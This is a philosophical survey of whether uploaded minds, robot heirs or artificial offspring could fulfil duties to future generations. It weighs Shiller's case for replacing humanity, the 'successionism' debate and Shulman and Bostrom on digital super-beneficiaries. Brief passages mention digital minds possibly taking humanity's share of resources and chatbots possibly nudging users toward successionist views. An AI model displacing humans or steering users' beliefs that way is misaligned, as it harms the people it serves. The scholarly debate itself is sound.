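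In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord similarly argues for protecting humanity because human beings are the only beings known to respond to moral arguments, and without them nothing would push the world towards what is just. But he uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that it gives rise to. An uploaded mind or an artificial society could perhaps act on reasons, though an archive of moral philosophy can't.

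### Work that needs successors

Another explanation of why the future matters is that much of present life depends on it. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks his audience to imagine learning that they will live out a normal life but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after one's own death, since he doesn't believe that anyone survives death.

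He expects that few people would be indifferent to the asteroid, even though they would not be there to see it. So people care about more than their own experiences. He also expects that few would decide whether the asteroid was good news by weighing the end of all joy against the end of all torture. They would be dismayed, because valuing something partly means wanting it to last.

Many activities would also lose their appeal. A cure for cancer may be decades away, and even one found tomorrow could help patients only until the asteroid struck, so researchers might see little reason to go on. Scheffler thinks much the same would apply to building railways, reforming institutions and having children. Yet people happily do cancer research knowing that they will probably die before anybody finds a cure. The prospect of everyone else dying would make the work seem pointless in a way that the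 prospect of their own death does not. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of others matters more to us than our own.

People understandably abandon goals they can't reach, but Scheffler points out that they adopt goals whose success they will never see. They also take comfort in expecting friends, children or compatriots to outlive them, which makes the future feel "more like a party one had to leave early" than a room full of strangers. Traditions help in a similar way, because someone who keeps one up can think of the next generation as inheriting the values she has preserved.

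Scheffler admits that he is guessing how people would react, and that he speaks only for those who share his attitudes. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) describes his second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which all humans become infertile. Nobody dies early, but people lose interest even in food, sex and nature. The case usefully separates the absence of successors from the violent deaths of loved ones, but it comes from a novel and isn't evidence that real people would react this way.

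Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that so much would lose its value. Someone who plays the cello for its own sake could go on playing. A reviewer of *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review allows that demoralisation might spread even to simple pleasures that have nothing to do with the future. Cholbi objects to Scheffler's explanation of the hope that humanity continues, not to the hope itself. He argues that people who cared only about experiences, or only about the best consequences, would have at least as much reason for that hope. A hedonist, for instance, could look forward to all the pleasure later people would feel.

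If Scheffler is right, people have strong reasons to want successors, but that is not quite the same as owing it to anyone to produce them. His argument also gives different results for different projects. A composer who wants later audiences could be content with uploaded listeners who understand her music, and a physicist might be glad to have machines complete his theory. But a cancer researcher wants to spare people tumours, and a population without bodies would never get any, so it would not need her cure. An archive would be worse for all three, since it would store the score, the equations and the cure with nobody to use them.

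Whether a digital future would feel like a continuation of human life depends on who is in it. Uploaded grandchildren might tell stories about their grandmother and keep celebrating her feast days. A society of machines that were not copied from people could also learn her traditions, as immigrants often learn those of a new country, but it might have no interest in them.

### Humanity as something to cherish

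In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. He contrasts this reason for keeping humanity going with the aim of increasing the number of happy lives. Humanity is special, he says, partly because of language, rational thought, a sense of history, and the ability to respond to moral reasons and to make art.

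Someone can cherish a thing without wanting as much of it as possible, as a person who loves the Great Sphinx need not want a second one. Frick can therefore explain why humanity should last without saying that it should be as large as possible. He also wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state, so he has no reason to prolong a future of universal misery.

Finneron-Burns finds it ambiguous whether Frick means that individual humans have final value or that humanity as a whole does. Unlike the Sphinx, which can last without anyone making another, human beings die. If individual humans have final value, people could respect that value by treating everyone well and having no children, and humanity would end. Frick has told her that he doesn't intend this. If humanity as a whole has final value, she suggests that it resembles a forest. Someone who wants to preserve a forest needn't plant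 others elsewhere, but has to see that new trees replace the ones that fall. It remains unclear how many human beings make up humanity, and what counts as a human being.

Her own answer is that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She thinks that if machines replaced human beings, humanity would end even if the machines did everything human beings can do, and that this would be no better than extinction. She recognises that she must then explain why bodies matter, and she draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the universe's point of view and what matters to us. Which species writes symphonies may not matter from the universe's point of view, but it may matter to human beings because they feel kinship with their own kind.

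Kinship is a familiar reason for giving someone special concern. Parents save their own child before a stranger's without claiming that their child's life is worth more. But people have also used kinship to excuse contempt for foreigners, so it can't justify treating conscious machines badly. It is also unclear how far the feeling should extend. A woman might feel closer to her uploaded brother than to a distant descendant of *Homo sapiens* whose language and customs she wouldn't understand. Kinship gives human beings a good reason to continue their own kind, but this reason depends more than Frick's does on what people care about.

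### Whether the date matters

Humanity will end one day whatever anyone does. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) doubts that the timing matters from an impersonal standpoint. Whether the last human being dies in the year 3000 or the year 30,000, there will be a last generation, and nobody will be left afterwards to regret that it came so soon. In *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, Trisel (2004) finds Lenman's argument about the impersonal standpoint convincing.

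Lenman thinks people still have good reasons to care whether there will be future human beings, but more local ones, because they want children, pupils and readers who will come after them. Each generation has these reasons in turn, and other reasons can outweigh them, such as the expectation that a child would suffer greatly.

A supporter of the total view will answer that 27,000 more years would contain many more good lives. Another reply, which Jonathan Bennett first proposed and *Unfinished Business* develops, is that an early end would leave important business undone. The date of extinction can then matter impersonally, much as it matters whether a novelist dies before or after finishing the last chapter. Machines could complete some of this business, such as a full scientific theory of the universe, but hardly all of it. Torres quotes a 1971 article by I. F. Clarke that lists the brotherhood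 of man among humanity's unfinished tasks. Machines could not achieve that after all humans had died.

If Lenman is right, whether a digital successor would suffice depends on what people now want. Some would be happy to leave their life's work to an uploaded pupil, but a digital successor would not satisfy a couple who hope to hold a grandchild.

### Grounds and digital forms compared

The table assumes that the uploaded minds and machine successors are conscious and live well. If they are not conscious, they add no more to total well-being than an archive does.

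| Ground | What it protects | Archive | Uploaded minds | Machine successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | The sum of well-being | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contractualism | The interests of existing people | Some comfort for the last generation | Some comfort, and perhaps survival for those who agree to upload | Care and some comfort, but no answer to people denied children |
| Jonas's imperative | Genuine human life that can take responsibility | No | Perhaps, if a living body isn't essential to such a life | Contested |
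| Scheffler on what we value | Practices, projects and ties to later people | Only if somebody uses it | Largely, except where a project concerns bodies | Partly, if they take up the practices |
| Frick on final value | Humanity itself, in a flourishing state | No | Contested | Only if they count as part of humanity |
| Finneron-Burns on kinship | Embodied human beings with reason and culture | No | No | No |
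| Lenman on local concern | Successors whom people now want | Rarely | For some people | For fewer people |

Whether uploaded minds could preserve what Frick values depends on what it takes for humanity, like a forest, to survive the replacement of its members. Humanity has already replaced all its members many times, and uploaded minds would keep its languages, its arts and its memory of the past. Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost if human generations followed one another without knowing that any came before. An uploaded society would avoid that loss better than those biological generations would. But every new member of humanity so far has been born to earlier ones and has grown up and aged in a body. A forester would not say that a forest had survived if a perfect working model replaced each fallen oak, even though the models might keep the shade and the birdsong.

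Both sides may be partly right, because what a person who cherishes humanity should want depends on whether embodied people could survive. If a plague were about to kill everyone, that person should want uploading, since it would save a great deal of what is valuable in humanity. But if embodied people could live on, the same person would have good reason to refuse to replace them with uploads. Mogensen notes that some philosophers, including G. A. Cohen, stress the importance of conserving valuable things that already exist. Someone who values a cathedral in this way won't agree to demolish it for a better building, and need not agree to end embodied human life for a better society of uploads.

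Whether machine successors could satisfy Jonas's imperative depends on what responsibility requires. Ord's reasoning suggests that machines would be adequate successors if they could recognise moral reasons and act on them, because there would still be a moral universe, though with different inhabitants. Jonas's wording is narrower. He speaks of genuine human life, and his earlier work on biology suggests that he chose those words deliberately. He argued there that an organism has a concern of its own because it must keep taking in matter to survive, while a machine has no such concern. His model of responsibility is a parent faced with a newborn child, who will die if nobody acts.

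A machine that looked after a child reliably and could explain why would seriously challenge this view. Perhaps something that has never been hungry can still understand a baby's hunger. But people would have to judge from the machine's behaviour whether it was responding to the baby's need or only imitating what a responsible agent would do. Jonas also held that when humanity's existence is at stake, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one, because nobody has the right to gamble with it. Someone who accepts that rule could welcome responsible machines as company for human beings, but could not let human beings die out on the assumption that the machines would take over their responsibilities.

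## Arguments for letting machines succeed humanity

Several writers are more willing than Jonas to see machines succeed humanity, but they mean different things by it. Some argue that people should make way for machines because machines would have better lives. Others want machines ready to take over if human extinction cannot be prevented. A more modest view is that machines could carry on what people value while human beings continue as well. Only the first argument gives a reason to end humanity when it could go on. Someone can prefer leaving the Earth to thoughtful robots over leaving it to nobody without agreeing that robots should replace future generations who could live there.

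### Making way for better lives

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create beings with much better lives. His argument has five premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and prejudice, so these beings could live much better lives than people do.
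3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would do more good supporting artificial beings than supporting human ones.
5. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people already alive.
6. Therefore people should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote its resources to artificial beings.

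Shiller assumes the first premise without defending it. He says it is very reasonable to doubt that anyone could make such minds, and even more reasonable to doubt that anyone could know they had succeeded. He warns that these doubts don't settle the moral question, because a better understanding of minds might remove them. But people can wait for that understanding before acting, and they couldn't correct a mistake once they had died out.

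The second premise rests on the fact that evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. Designers could aim at happiness directly, but they might have other aims. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that if companies treated digital minds as they now treat software, they might keep erasing "obsolete" minds to make room for more productive ones. Enormous numbers of mature minds would then live very briefly. Shiller's premise is that good artificial lives would be possible, but his conclusion is attractive only if people would create them.

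Shiller derives the third premise from the widely accepted principle that we shouldn't benefit ourselves if later generations would lose far more than we gain. Someone who accepts a duty not to worsen the future but denies any duty to improve it has to explain the difference, and Shiller doubts that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it can do so. He adds that, because of the non-identity problem, a ban on lowering well-being can only mean that we shouldn't choose a worse-off population over a better-off one, which already favours creating the better-off one. Most large policies also do both harm and good in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, hardly any would be permissible.

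Rights could also explain the difference. Piet, who fell ill from the leaking nuclear waste, perhaps had a right not to be poisoned, while a happy machine that nobody builds has no rights to violate. So people can condemn the leak without accepting a duty to create happier beings. A weaker form of Shiller's principle still has some appeal, because most of us would see some reason to prefer a happier future even if nobody in either future had a complaint.

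The fourth premise is plausible if artificial minds turn out to need few resources to run, since human bodies need farmland and houses. But it supports at most a smaller human population, not complete extinction. Shiller himself says that keeping a token number of human beings in small communities would be consistent with the spirit of his proposal.

### From a better world to permission

People could agree that a world of happy machines would be better than ours without agreeing that anyone may end ours to bring it about. Similarly, a landlord may be right that another family would enjoy a flat more than his tenants do, and the tenants might generously decide to move, but the other family's greater enjoyment doesn't entitle him to evict them.

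Shiller accepts strict limits on how humanity could end. He rules out force and suicide, and he would not bar anyone from having natural children. Each generation might be much smaller than the last, and the final human beings would have their artificial progeny for company. He concludes only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing for us to do", and leaves open whether people would be wrong to refuse.

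These limits make the proposal much less alarming, but they are hard to reconcile with the aim of extinction. If a few thousand people keep having children, humanity survives, and under these limits nobody may stop them. Shiller has at most given each person a reason not to have children. Extinction would require everyone to act on that reason, and he hasn't given anyone permission to bring it about.

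The limits also don't follow from the third premise, which requires sacrifices that are small compared with the benefit. If the benefit is a lasting utopia for trillions, ruining a million lives would be small in comparison. Shiller avoids this by requiring that the last human beings live in relative comfort. The reason for this humane condition seems to be that people have claims that a larger benefit to others can't override. Once we admit such claims, we have to ask whether they include a claim to continue one's family or to live among other human beings, and we can't answer that by comparing total well-being.

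Shiller allows that readers may take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They can deny that people could make or recognise artificial minds, or that such minds could replace what is valuable in us. They can also hold that we owe little to future generations, a view he considers extreme.

### People as containers of welfare

Critics can also object that the argument counts only the happiness in a life, which makes the person living it replaceable by anyone who would be happier. A mother whose son is often miserable wants him to be happier, not replaced by a happier boy.

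Shiller doesn't discuss this objection by name, but he answers three others that bear on it. The first is that imperfection gives human life depth. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections would benefit them, and that human beings are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery by luck. Parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that they will value solvency more later. The second objection is that it would be better to improve human beings than to replace them. He replies that starting afresh will probably be easier than repairing a body that wasn't designed for repair. The third is that human beings add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than people do, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings just to add variety.

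In all three replies, human beings matter for something they supply, and machines could supply more of it. The objection is to valuing people this way. Shiller challenges critics to say what is valuable in us that machines couldn't replace, and finds it arbitrary to prize the obvious candidate, naturalness. But the mother doesn't love her son for a quality that no other boy has. If people can value humanity in a similar way, as Frick thinks, they don't need to name a quality that machines would lack.

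The objection is strongest against killing someone to make room for someone happier, which Shiller also rejects. It has less force if people simply have fewer children, because no existing person is then replaced by a machine. Shiller's reasoning can also be taken further than most readers would accept. In a footnote, he describes a further thesis as about equally plausible, that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use its resources for artificial creatures. This would end the suffering of wild animals, but it would also eliminate the animals themselves. Anyone who sees that as a reason to hesitate probably thinks animals matter for more than their welfare.

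### Heirs in case of extinction

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, start from nearly the opposite position, that human beings collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, so people should preserve humanity if they can. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who measures a thing's importance by how much it contributes to the value of the domain it belongs to. If nothing outside the Earth has value, life on Earth accounts for all the value in the universe, and losing it would be a loss on a cosmic scale.

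They then imagine a slow disaster, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses. A sudden nuclear war would leave no time to prepare heirs unless people had already done so. Their proposal borrows from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a humanoid robot, Klara, is the companion of a sick girl, Josie. Josie's mother commissions a perfect likeness of her daughter and wants Klara to learn Josie's manner well enough to take her place if she dies.

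Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that robots could study particular people and reproduce their posture, voice, knowledge, affections and tastes. These robots would be imitations rather than uploaded minds, because they would receive memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, without any brain scan. Other robots might combine typical human psychology with chosen traits instead of copying a particular person.

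Lavazza and Vilaça think such robots would probably not be conscious as people are, and admit that the robots would preserve only part of the value of a world of conscious human beings. They still see two reasons to make the robots. The robots could behave morally without moral feelings, as Klara does when she gives up a component for Josie's sake. They might also try to restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms, until beings like us existed again. Lavazza and Vilaça conclude that the robots' value would lie between that of a tool and that of a person.

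The hope of restarting life is the more persuasive reason, because it holds even if the robots themselves don't matter. They would be rather like the keepers of a seed bank. But nobody knows how to make human beings from chemicals, and any people who eventually appeared would not be the ones who had died.

### Choosing the heirs by algorithm

Building billions of sophisticated robots would probably be impossible, so somebody would have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to give the young priority, whether to exclude criminals, and whether to favour artists, who can express a wide range of feeling, or old people who have lived through a great deal. A population of kind and submissive Klaras might not make the best society. Lavazza and Vilaça suspect that governments and voters would not agree in time, and suggest that a machine-learning system could choose both the people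 and the traits. Voters might decide to hand it that choice.

An algorithm might help check whether a mixture of traits was likely to produce a stable society, but someone would first have to give it a goal. If its designers told it to favour peaceful and cooperative people, a community that prizes courage or piety could reasonably ask who had chosen that goal. Lavazza and Vilaça recognise that both designers and data can be biased, and they want the system to be fair and explicable. But people who disagree about what is worth preserving will also disagree about what would make its choice fair.

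Walter Glannon raised some of these difficulties in the same journal, *Philosophy & Technology*, and asked whether creating such successors could produce any value. Lavazza and Vilaça replied in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), where they describe the robots as witnesses to what human beings had done. They also question whether artificial successors would be categorically different from us, citing a study by Mei and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 behaved much like randomly sampled people in tests of trust, fairness and cooperation. The study is poor evidence on that point, since similar behaviour doesn't show similar experience. Lavazza and Vilaça agree with Glannon that machine learning can't guarantee better successors, because nobody has a neutral standpoint from which to choose them.

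In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) worries that planning for artificial successors means accepting human extinction too soon and takes effort away from preventing it. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of such successors might stop a hostile superintelligence. Erler answers that machines able to do that could presumably prevent human extinction.

Erler doubts the value of non-conscious heirs. He allows that if mental states are purely functional, people might in theory survive as unconscious machines that keep their memories and plans. But he asks how many of us would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even one who played the piano brilliantly. He also imagines a world of systems like the game-playing program AlphaZero, which keep improving at science and the arts with nobody to notice. If such a world has little value, there is little reason to make heirs until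 people know how to make conscious ones.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that the robots would be an insurance policy, and that people can work on prevention at the same time. They add that successors might be partly biological, using human brain tissue grown in a laboratory, which might bring them closer to consciousness. The insurance comparison is a good one, but it also shows how little the plan would do to fulfil obligations to human beings. When a house burns down, the insurer compensates an owner who is still alive. After extinction, robots could preserve some of what human beings cared about, but they couldn't compensate the people who had died.

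### Artificial offspring

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that people have reason to create such offspring, and his reasons concern people alive now. He takes up Scheffler's view that much of the meaning in our lives depends on others living after us, and concludes that we have reason to make it more likely that somebody will. He thinks artificial offspring could do this better than children can, though he doesn't ask human beings to stop having children.

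Danaher changes Scheffler's account to reach this conclusion. Scheffler writes about later human beings, whereas Danaher thinks human-like beings would be enough if they shared many of our values and projects. He infers that genes are not what matters from Scheffler's infertility case, where people despair at the end of humanity and not only at the loss of their own descendants. He also thinks a future is better for us if it is less fragile and its inhabitants continue worthwhile projects in science, art and morality.

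Danaher gives several reasons why artificial offspring might be superior. They could work on a problem tirelessly, and without needing air or water they could travel to other stars before the sun destroys the Earth. Nobody would have to go through pregnancy to make them, and they might have a warning system in place of pain. But he concedes that people could also have biological children, and he claims only that there is a reason to build artificial offspring, which other considerations might outweigh.

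Danaher changes Scheffler's asteroid case so that the entire next generation is artificial, to show that we could care about artificial beings as much as about later humans. He expects we would feel similar dismay. Perhaps we would, but people can also grieve over the loss of a second-best future. A better test would start with universal infertility and then add flourishing artificial offspring. If most people's despair disappeared, that would support his view. If they were glad of the machines but still mourned the children nobody would have, the machines would have given them only part of what they wanted.

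Danaher considers the objection that vulnerability is central to what people value, especially in raising a child. He answers that artificial offspring could still have accidents or lose power, and might begin life dependent on others. Such offspring would be more like us, but they would also lose some of the sturdiness that was supposed to make them superior.

Danaher's case is strongest when human and artificial offspring both exist. A mathematician with no children might then leave her unfinished proof to an artificial pupil, while her neighbour leaves his orchard to his daughter. Nobody would have to decide which heir better continued humanity. But Danaher's reasons concern the meaning of our present lives, so they don't show that creating the artificial pupil would fulfil a duty to anyone.

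### The dispute over successionism

In 2025 and 2026, people who work on or write about AI argued over these ideas under the name "successionism", which Andrew Critch coined. The word covers both the view that machines should make the important decisions and the view that a world with no human beings left could be as good as ours or better. Someone can hold either view without the other; they might, for example, welcome AI judges and ministers but still want them to govern human beings.

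Daniel Faggella, who held a symposium called "Worthy Successor", asks what an AI would have to be like to deserve to take humanity's place. Sympathetic readers think he is questioning whether humans must always be in charge, without assuming that machines will replace them. Opponents doubt that anyone can define worthiness. If worthiness means complexity, random noise might be the worthiest thing in the universe, and if it means entropy, a thin cloud of gas might be. This objection works against simple formulas but not against Shiller's list of traits such as kindness, wisdom and good humour.

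Nina Panickssery concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that only biological human beings could meet. She opposes successionism because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar qualities. She wouldn't have her family sterilised or killed to make room for kinder and cleverer people. She can accept great changes if each generation creates and endorses the next, as happened when apes evolved into human beings. She contrasts this with an imagined case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. If human extinction were almost certain anyway, she would favour trying to build a worthy AI successor.

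Critics reply that a preference isn't worth keeping just because it's inborn. People may also have an inborn urge to hurt their opponents, and they try to control it. A defender of Panickssery can answer that the urge to hurt opponents damages much else that people care about, whereas wanting grandchildren usually doesn't. But wanting grandchildren might do such damage if keeping the world human meant leaving no room for conscious machines. Other critics expect people to come to love artificial beings, perhaps more than they love one another. That may happen, but it doesn't give people who feel differently now a reason to give up having children.

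Jan Kulveit tries to explain why successionism spreads. Many people who build AI fear it could be disastrous, but they also want to believe they are doing good and the future will be bright. A story in which AI is humanity's noble heir relieves that tension. Kulveit thinks chatbots may spread milder versions of this story when they talk to users about partnership with AI and cosmic evolution.

Some of Kulveit's critics point out that one could tell a similar story about his own side. People who warn about AI may enjoy feeling that they have seen a terrible secret. Kulveit answers that questions about ultimate value are so hard that clever people can find deep-sounding reasons for almost any view, which leaves more room for wishful thinking. He adds that hardly any philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he describes. Shiller is a partial exception, though he rules out force. Even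 if Kulveit is right about successionists' motives, that doesn't make their arguments false, though it does give readers a reason to check them carefully.

### Racism or family loyalty

Shiller warns that attachment to our own existence biases us in favour of our own sex, race or species. The charge of speciesism is that preferring human beings because they belong to *Homo sapiens* is like preferring white people because they are white. Panickssery compares the preference to family loyalty, which suggests that it is innocent.

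Parents who love their own children most can accept that other parents are entitled to do the same. Racists have usually claimed that their own group is superior, but some have said only that each race should look after its own, and then refused other people work, votes or safety. So granting others the same preference isn't enough to make one's own innocent. It also matters how people treat those they don't prefer. For example, a father may read to his own son and not to the boy next door, but he may not take the other boy's dinner.

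By that standard, wanting humanity to continue needn't be anything like racism. A couple who have a baby instead of building an artificial child don't discriminate against the artificial child, because it doesn't exist. Once conscious machines do exist, denying them protection from cruelty because they are machines would be much closer to racism.

The comparison with family also has a weakness, because relatives usually know one another, while most members of a species are strangers. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if people may favour members of their community, this would include digital minds that work as advisers or personal assistants. Somebody might have closer ties to such a mind than to a human on the other side of the world. Family loyalty therefore supports people's wish for children and grandchildren better than it supports a general preference for human strangers over machines.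 To defend the general preference, Panickssery would have to rely on a wider feeling of kinship, which not everyone shares.

### The claims of digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would owe to digital minds once they existed. They call a mind a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human does. Such a mind might need fewer resources to support, think thousands of times faster, enjoy more intense pleasures or have desires that are very easy to satisfy. Digital minds could also copy themselves quickly, so even those with ordinary needs would together have enormous claims. These claims would be a serious problem even for people who reject utilitarianism.

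After machines take over most jobs, a state might pay everyone an equal basic income. If digital minds have an equal right to it and multiply rapidly, each share could fall below what a human being needs to survive while still supporting a digital mind. If the state tried to give everybody an equal benefit instead, it might spend its money on another year of life for a digital mind rather than another day for a human being. Equal votes would also give digital minds control of taxes and property once they were a large enough majority.

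Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They think some special rules for digital minds might still be fair, and not prejudice against machines, because humans who could reproduce as easily might face similar limits. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit how many babies anyone could make. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, they might have to share one vote with their duplicates.

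Shulman and Bostrom also compare three ways to divide resources: everything to human beings, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and the rest to human beings. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the third division is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. Digital minds might also make the world so rich that most human beings would consider this division at least 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves. The figures are only illustrative, but they count heavily against Shiller's conclusion, because if a tiny share would let humanity flourish, there is almost nothing to gain by ending humanity. As Shulman and Bostrom recognise, it would be difficult to stop super-beneficiaries from taking humanity's share.

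None of this shows that digital minds would fulfil what people owe to human beings. If a woman who owes her brother £500 gives the money to a neighbour who has lost everything in a fire, she may have done the right thing, but she still owes her brother. Likewise, digital minds with strong claims would add to what people owe, and meeting those claims would not fulfil obligations to human beings. Digital minds could still help to fulfil a duty to increase total well-being that is owed to no one in particular, but they would do so by living well, not by having claims.

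Such claims might even make digital minds less suitable as heirs. People could program a tool to finish their cathedrals or keep their festivals, but if Danaher's artificial offspring are persons, they may choose to do something else.

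## The ability of future people to choose how to live

Human heirs have always been able to abandon what their elders hoped they would carry on, and many people think each generation owes the next the freedom to do so. This obligation differs from an obligation to leave later people well off. A rich man might leave his granddaughter a large income for life, on condition that she live in a resort he has picked and never take a job, and leave his grandson a small workshop, modest savings and a good education. The granddaughter would be richer, but her grandfather would have made most of the large decisions in her life. The grandson could keep the workshop, sell it or take up other work.

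People need more than permission to choose how they live. A woman can't really choose to farm if the soil has blown away, nobody is left to teach her, or a landlord can evict her at will. Leaving future people choices therefore means leaving them some wealth and knowledge, a range of options, and the power to act on their decisions. A simulated world might supply a great deal of wealth, but it is less clear that it could supply the knowledge, options and power.

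### Savings, options and an open future

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked how much each generation should save for the next. He imagined people who must agree on a rule without knowing which generation they belong to. They might live late and inherit almost nothing if the rule required little saving, or be among the poor who had to save if it required a lot. Rawls later said more simply that they should choose the rate of saving they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Under the resulting "just savings principle", each generation maintains just institutions and puts aside some capital, including knowledge and skills, until society can support those institutions securely. After that, a generation need not make its successors richer.

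The aim of Rawls's just savings principle is a society whose members have equal liberties and can live by their own plans. A generation that made its successors rich but put them under the control of benevolent guardians would fail them, however much it saved. But the principle doesn't require that future people have forests or bodies, so a simulated society with secure liberties might satisfy it.

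In United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity*, the international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss argues that people who didn't know when they would live would want to inherit the Earth in at least as good a condition as any earlier generation had it. She proposes three principles for what each generation should pass on. "Conservation of options" requires it to maintain the diversity of natural and cultural resources, so that later people can solve their own problems and follow their own values. "Conservation of quality" requires it to leave the planet in no worse condition than it received it. "Conservation of access" requires it to give its members fair access to what earlier generations left and to preserve that access for later ones.

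She separates options from quality with the example of a trust that holds shares in two energy companies and a computer company. If the trustee swaps these for shares in weaker companies in the same industries, the trust loses value but stays diverse. If he puts everything into a single oil company, the trust may keep its value but loses its diversity.

If everyone moved into a simulation, all human ways of life would depend on the same kind of machinery, even if the simulated world contained more landscapes, languages and trades than the Earth does. Keeping embodied communities and adding a digital one would instead spread the risk, much as a trustee who holds shares in an oil company might keep them and also invest in a new industry.

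Brown Weiss accepts change, since new technology can create options. She allows solar panels on land that could have grown crops, for example, partly because they save scarcer fuels. But she wants extreme caution before anyone destroys a unique resource, as a dam might. Her principles also don't require the present generation to predict what later people will want, which is useful here because nobody knows whether people in 2300 will want to have bodies.

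Joel Feinberg made a similar argument about individuals in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). A six-year-old can't yet choose a religion or a career, but Feinberg thought adults hold such choices in trust for her and violate her rights in advance if they close off those choices before she grows up. He discussed Amish parents in Wisconsin who took their children out of school at about fourteen. The parents were preparing their children well for farm life, but without further schooling the children would find it hard to become engineers.

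Nobody can keep every option open. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day probably won't also become an Olympic swimmer, and parents who let her try everything may leave her good at nothing. A child's right to an open future is more plausible if it protects a reasonable range of important choices. An upbringing the child cannot leave then violates the right more clearly than a narrow one does. According to *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future*, people disagree about whether cloning or genetic engineering would threaten the right, and how.

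Feinberg, in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, had already argued that preserving the world for remote descendants is a matter of justice and of respect for their rights. Together, the two arguments suggest that a whole generation could have a right to an open future. Even if someone born into a sealed simulation owed his existence to it, he might still have a complaint, like Piet. His would be that his ancestors had used up something they were holding for him.

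Feinberg's argument about children is hard to extend to future generations. A child already exists, whereas Feinberg thought that unborn people's rights depend on their coming into existence. So the argument can show what future people are owed if there are any, but not that there must be any. A child also has tendencies of her own, which Feinberg wanted parents to encourage, whereas the makers of a simulated child would decide its tendencies. They could give it no wish to climb a mountain and then point out that being unable to climb one deprived it of nothing it wanted.

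### What could replace the physical world

Economists disagree about whether present people owe later ones particular things or only the means to live well. Robert Solow argued that they owe only the means, because nobody knows what later people will like or what technology they will have. In his view, the present generation should leave them a general capacity to live as well as it does. It may use up its copper if it replaces the copper with something equally productive, such as machinery or knowledge. Economists call this view weak sustainability.

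Let M stand for the value of everything people have made or learned, and N for the value of nature. Weak sustainability requires only that M + N not fall. A country might start with M = 60 and N = 40, then cut down forests worth 30 and build schools and factories worth 35. Its total has risen from 100 to 105, so it passes. Strong sustainability adds the requirement that N, or the essential part of N, not fall. If the forests were essential, the country fails this requirement even though its total rose.

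Defenders of strong sustainability say that some things have no substitute. Fertile soil and the ozone layer keep people alive in ways factories can't. Other things are unique, like the landmarks Goodin thought money couldn't replace. Solow himself accepted that some places, such as Yosemite, deserve protection for their own sake, but he didn't think such cases could set the general rule.

On the weak view, a simulated world could in principle replace the physical one, provided that life in it was at least as good and somebody could keep the computers running. Data centres need metals, energy and cooling, so even a fully digital society would have to conserve part of nature.

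The strong view would normally forbid the replacement, but that depends on why the physical world is essential. If soil and clean air matter only because bodies need them, the argument for protecting them lapses once the simulation has replaced the last embodied people. If they matter because later people might want to live in bodies, they remain essential for as long as anyone might choose to.

Solow's argument from our ignorance of future people's tastes can also support his opponents. A general capacity helps people with unknown tastes only if they can convert it into whatever they end up wanting. Money usually works like this, because its owner can buy bread or books. A simulated society could inherit great wealth and still lack this general capacity, because it couldn't bring back a living human population and the forests it had known unless somebody had found a way to restart humanity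 from stored material.

### Three declarations

Governments and lawyers have also tried to state what present generations owe later ones. UNESCO's member states adopted the *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997). Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues drafted the *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023), which human rights experts then adopted. National leaders approved the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* at a summit in September 2024.

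| Text | On freedom of choice | On continuing humankind | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, 1997 | Later generations should have full freedom to choose their political, economic and social systems, and be able to keep their cultural and religious diversity | Present generations should strive to perpetuate humankind, and nothing may undermine the "nature and form of human life" | Not binding |
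| Liebenberg and colleagues, 2023 | Future generations have a right to self-determination, and states must give them effective representation | The rights belong to generations that will exist, and states must guard against irreparable harm to the Earth's ability to sustain human life | Opinion of experts, partly restating binding law |
| United Nations, 2024 | Later generations should have the opportunity to thrive, but no clause covers choosing their own systems | No clause, though the text assumes that they will inherit the planet | Political commitment, not binding |

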